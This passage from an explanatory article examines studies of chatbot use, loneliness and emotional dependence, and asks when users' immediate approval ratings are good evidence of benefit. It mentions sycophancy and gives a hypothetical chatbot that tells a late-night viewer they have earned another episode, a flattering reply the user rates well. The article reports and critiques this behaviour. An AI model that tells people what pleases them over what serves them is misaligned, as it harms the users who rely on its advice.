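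Time spent was more clearly related to the results. People who used the chatbot more each day were lonelier at the end, socialised less, depended on it more and showed more signs of compulsive use, even after the researchers adjusted for starting scores on each measure. But the researchers didn't randomly assign time, so loneliness may have caused the heavier use. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, a companion report from 2025, lists the team's preregistered questions, which concern voices and topics, not time.

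The comparisons between voices and text have a related problem. The expressive voice made people spend longer with the chatbot (6.2 minutes a day, against 4.4 for text), so comparing people who spent the same amount of time leaves out part of its effect. The trial also had no group without a chatbot. Loneliness fell slightly overall, and so did socialising, but Fang and colleagues point out that holidays or the season could account for both.

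Most participants talked for only about as long as the researchers asked, and 72% had never used a companion chatbot. The results therefore provide little evidence about people who talk to a chatbot for hours every night. Sharma and colleagues cite two other randomised trials from 2025, by Kirk and colleagues and by Luettgau and colleagues, which studied longer-term use and found no discernible lasting benefit to psychological or social wellbeing.

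### When approval is good evidence

These studies suggest that approval is most trustworthy when people can check an answer before they rate it. People can run a program that a chatbot writes for them, but they can't judge its advice on buying a television until the television arrives, and if they ask whether to leave a partner, they may never know what would have happened otherwise. A developer could therefore give immediate ratings more weight for programming than for personal advice, where the risks in Anthropic's study were concentrated.

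None of these studies compared people's approval of a chatbot with their wellbeing over several months. A developer could do this by randomly assigning consenting users to a chatbot trained on immediate ratings or one trained on ratings from a week later, then tracking their mood, sleep and friendships. Newer models might also give different results, since all the models studied date from 2025 or earlier. Anthropic reports that sycophancy has declined from one generation of models to the next but has not disappeared.

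Delayed ratings would correct only some errors. Suppose the late-night viewer asks a chatbot at midnight whether one more episode would do any harm, and it replies that they have earned it. The viewer would probably give the reply a thumbs up. By the next afternoon, a viewer who had planned an early night might change the rating. A viewer who wrongly believes that five hours' sleep suits them would leave it unchanged, like the users who acted on false beliefs and remained satisfied. The developer would need evidence from outside the conversation, such as sleep records, to discover the problem.
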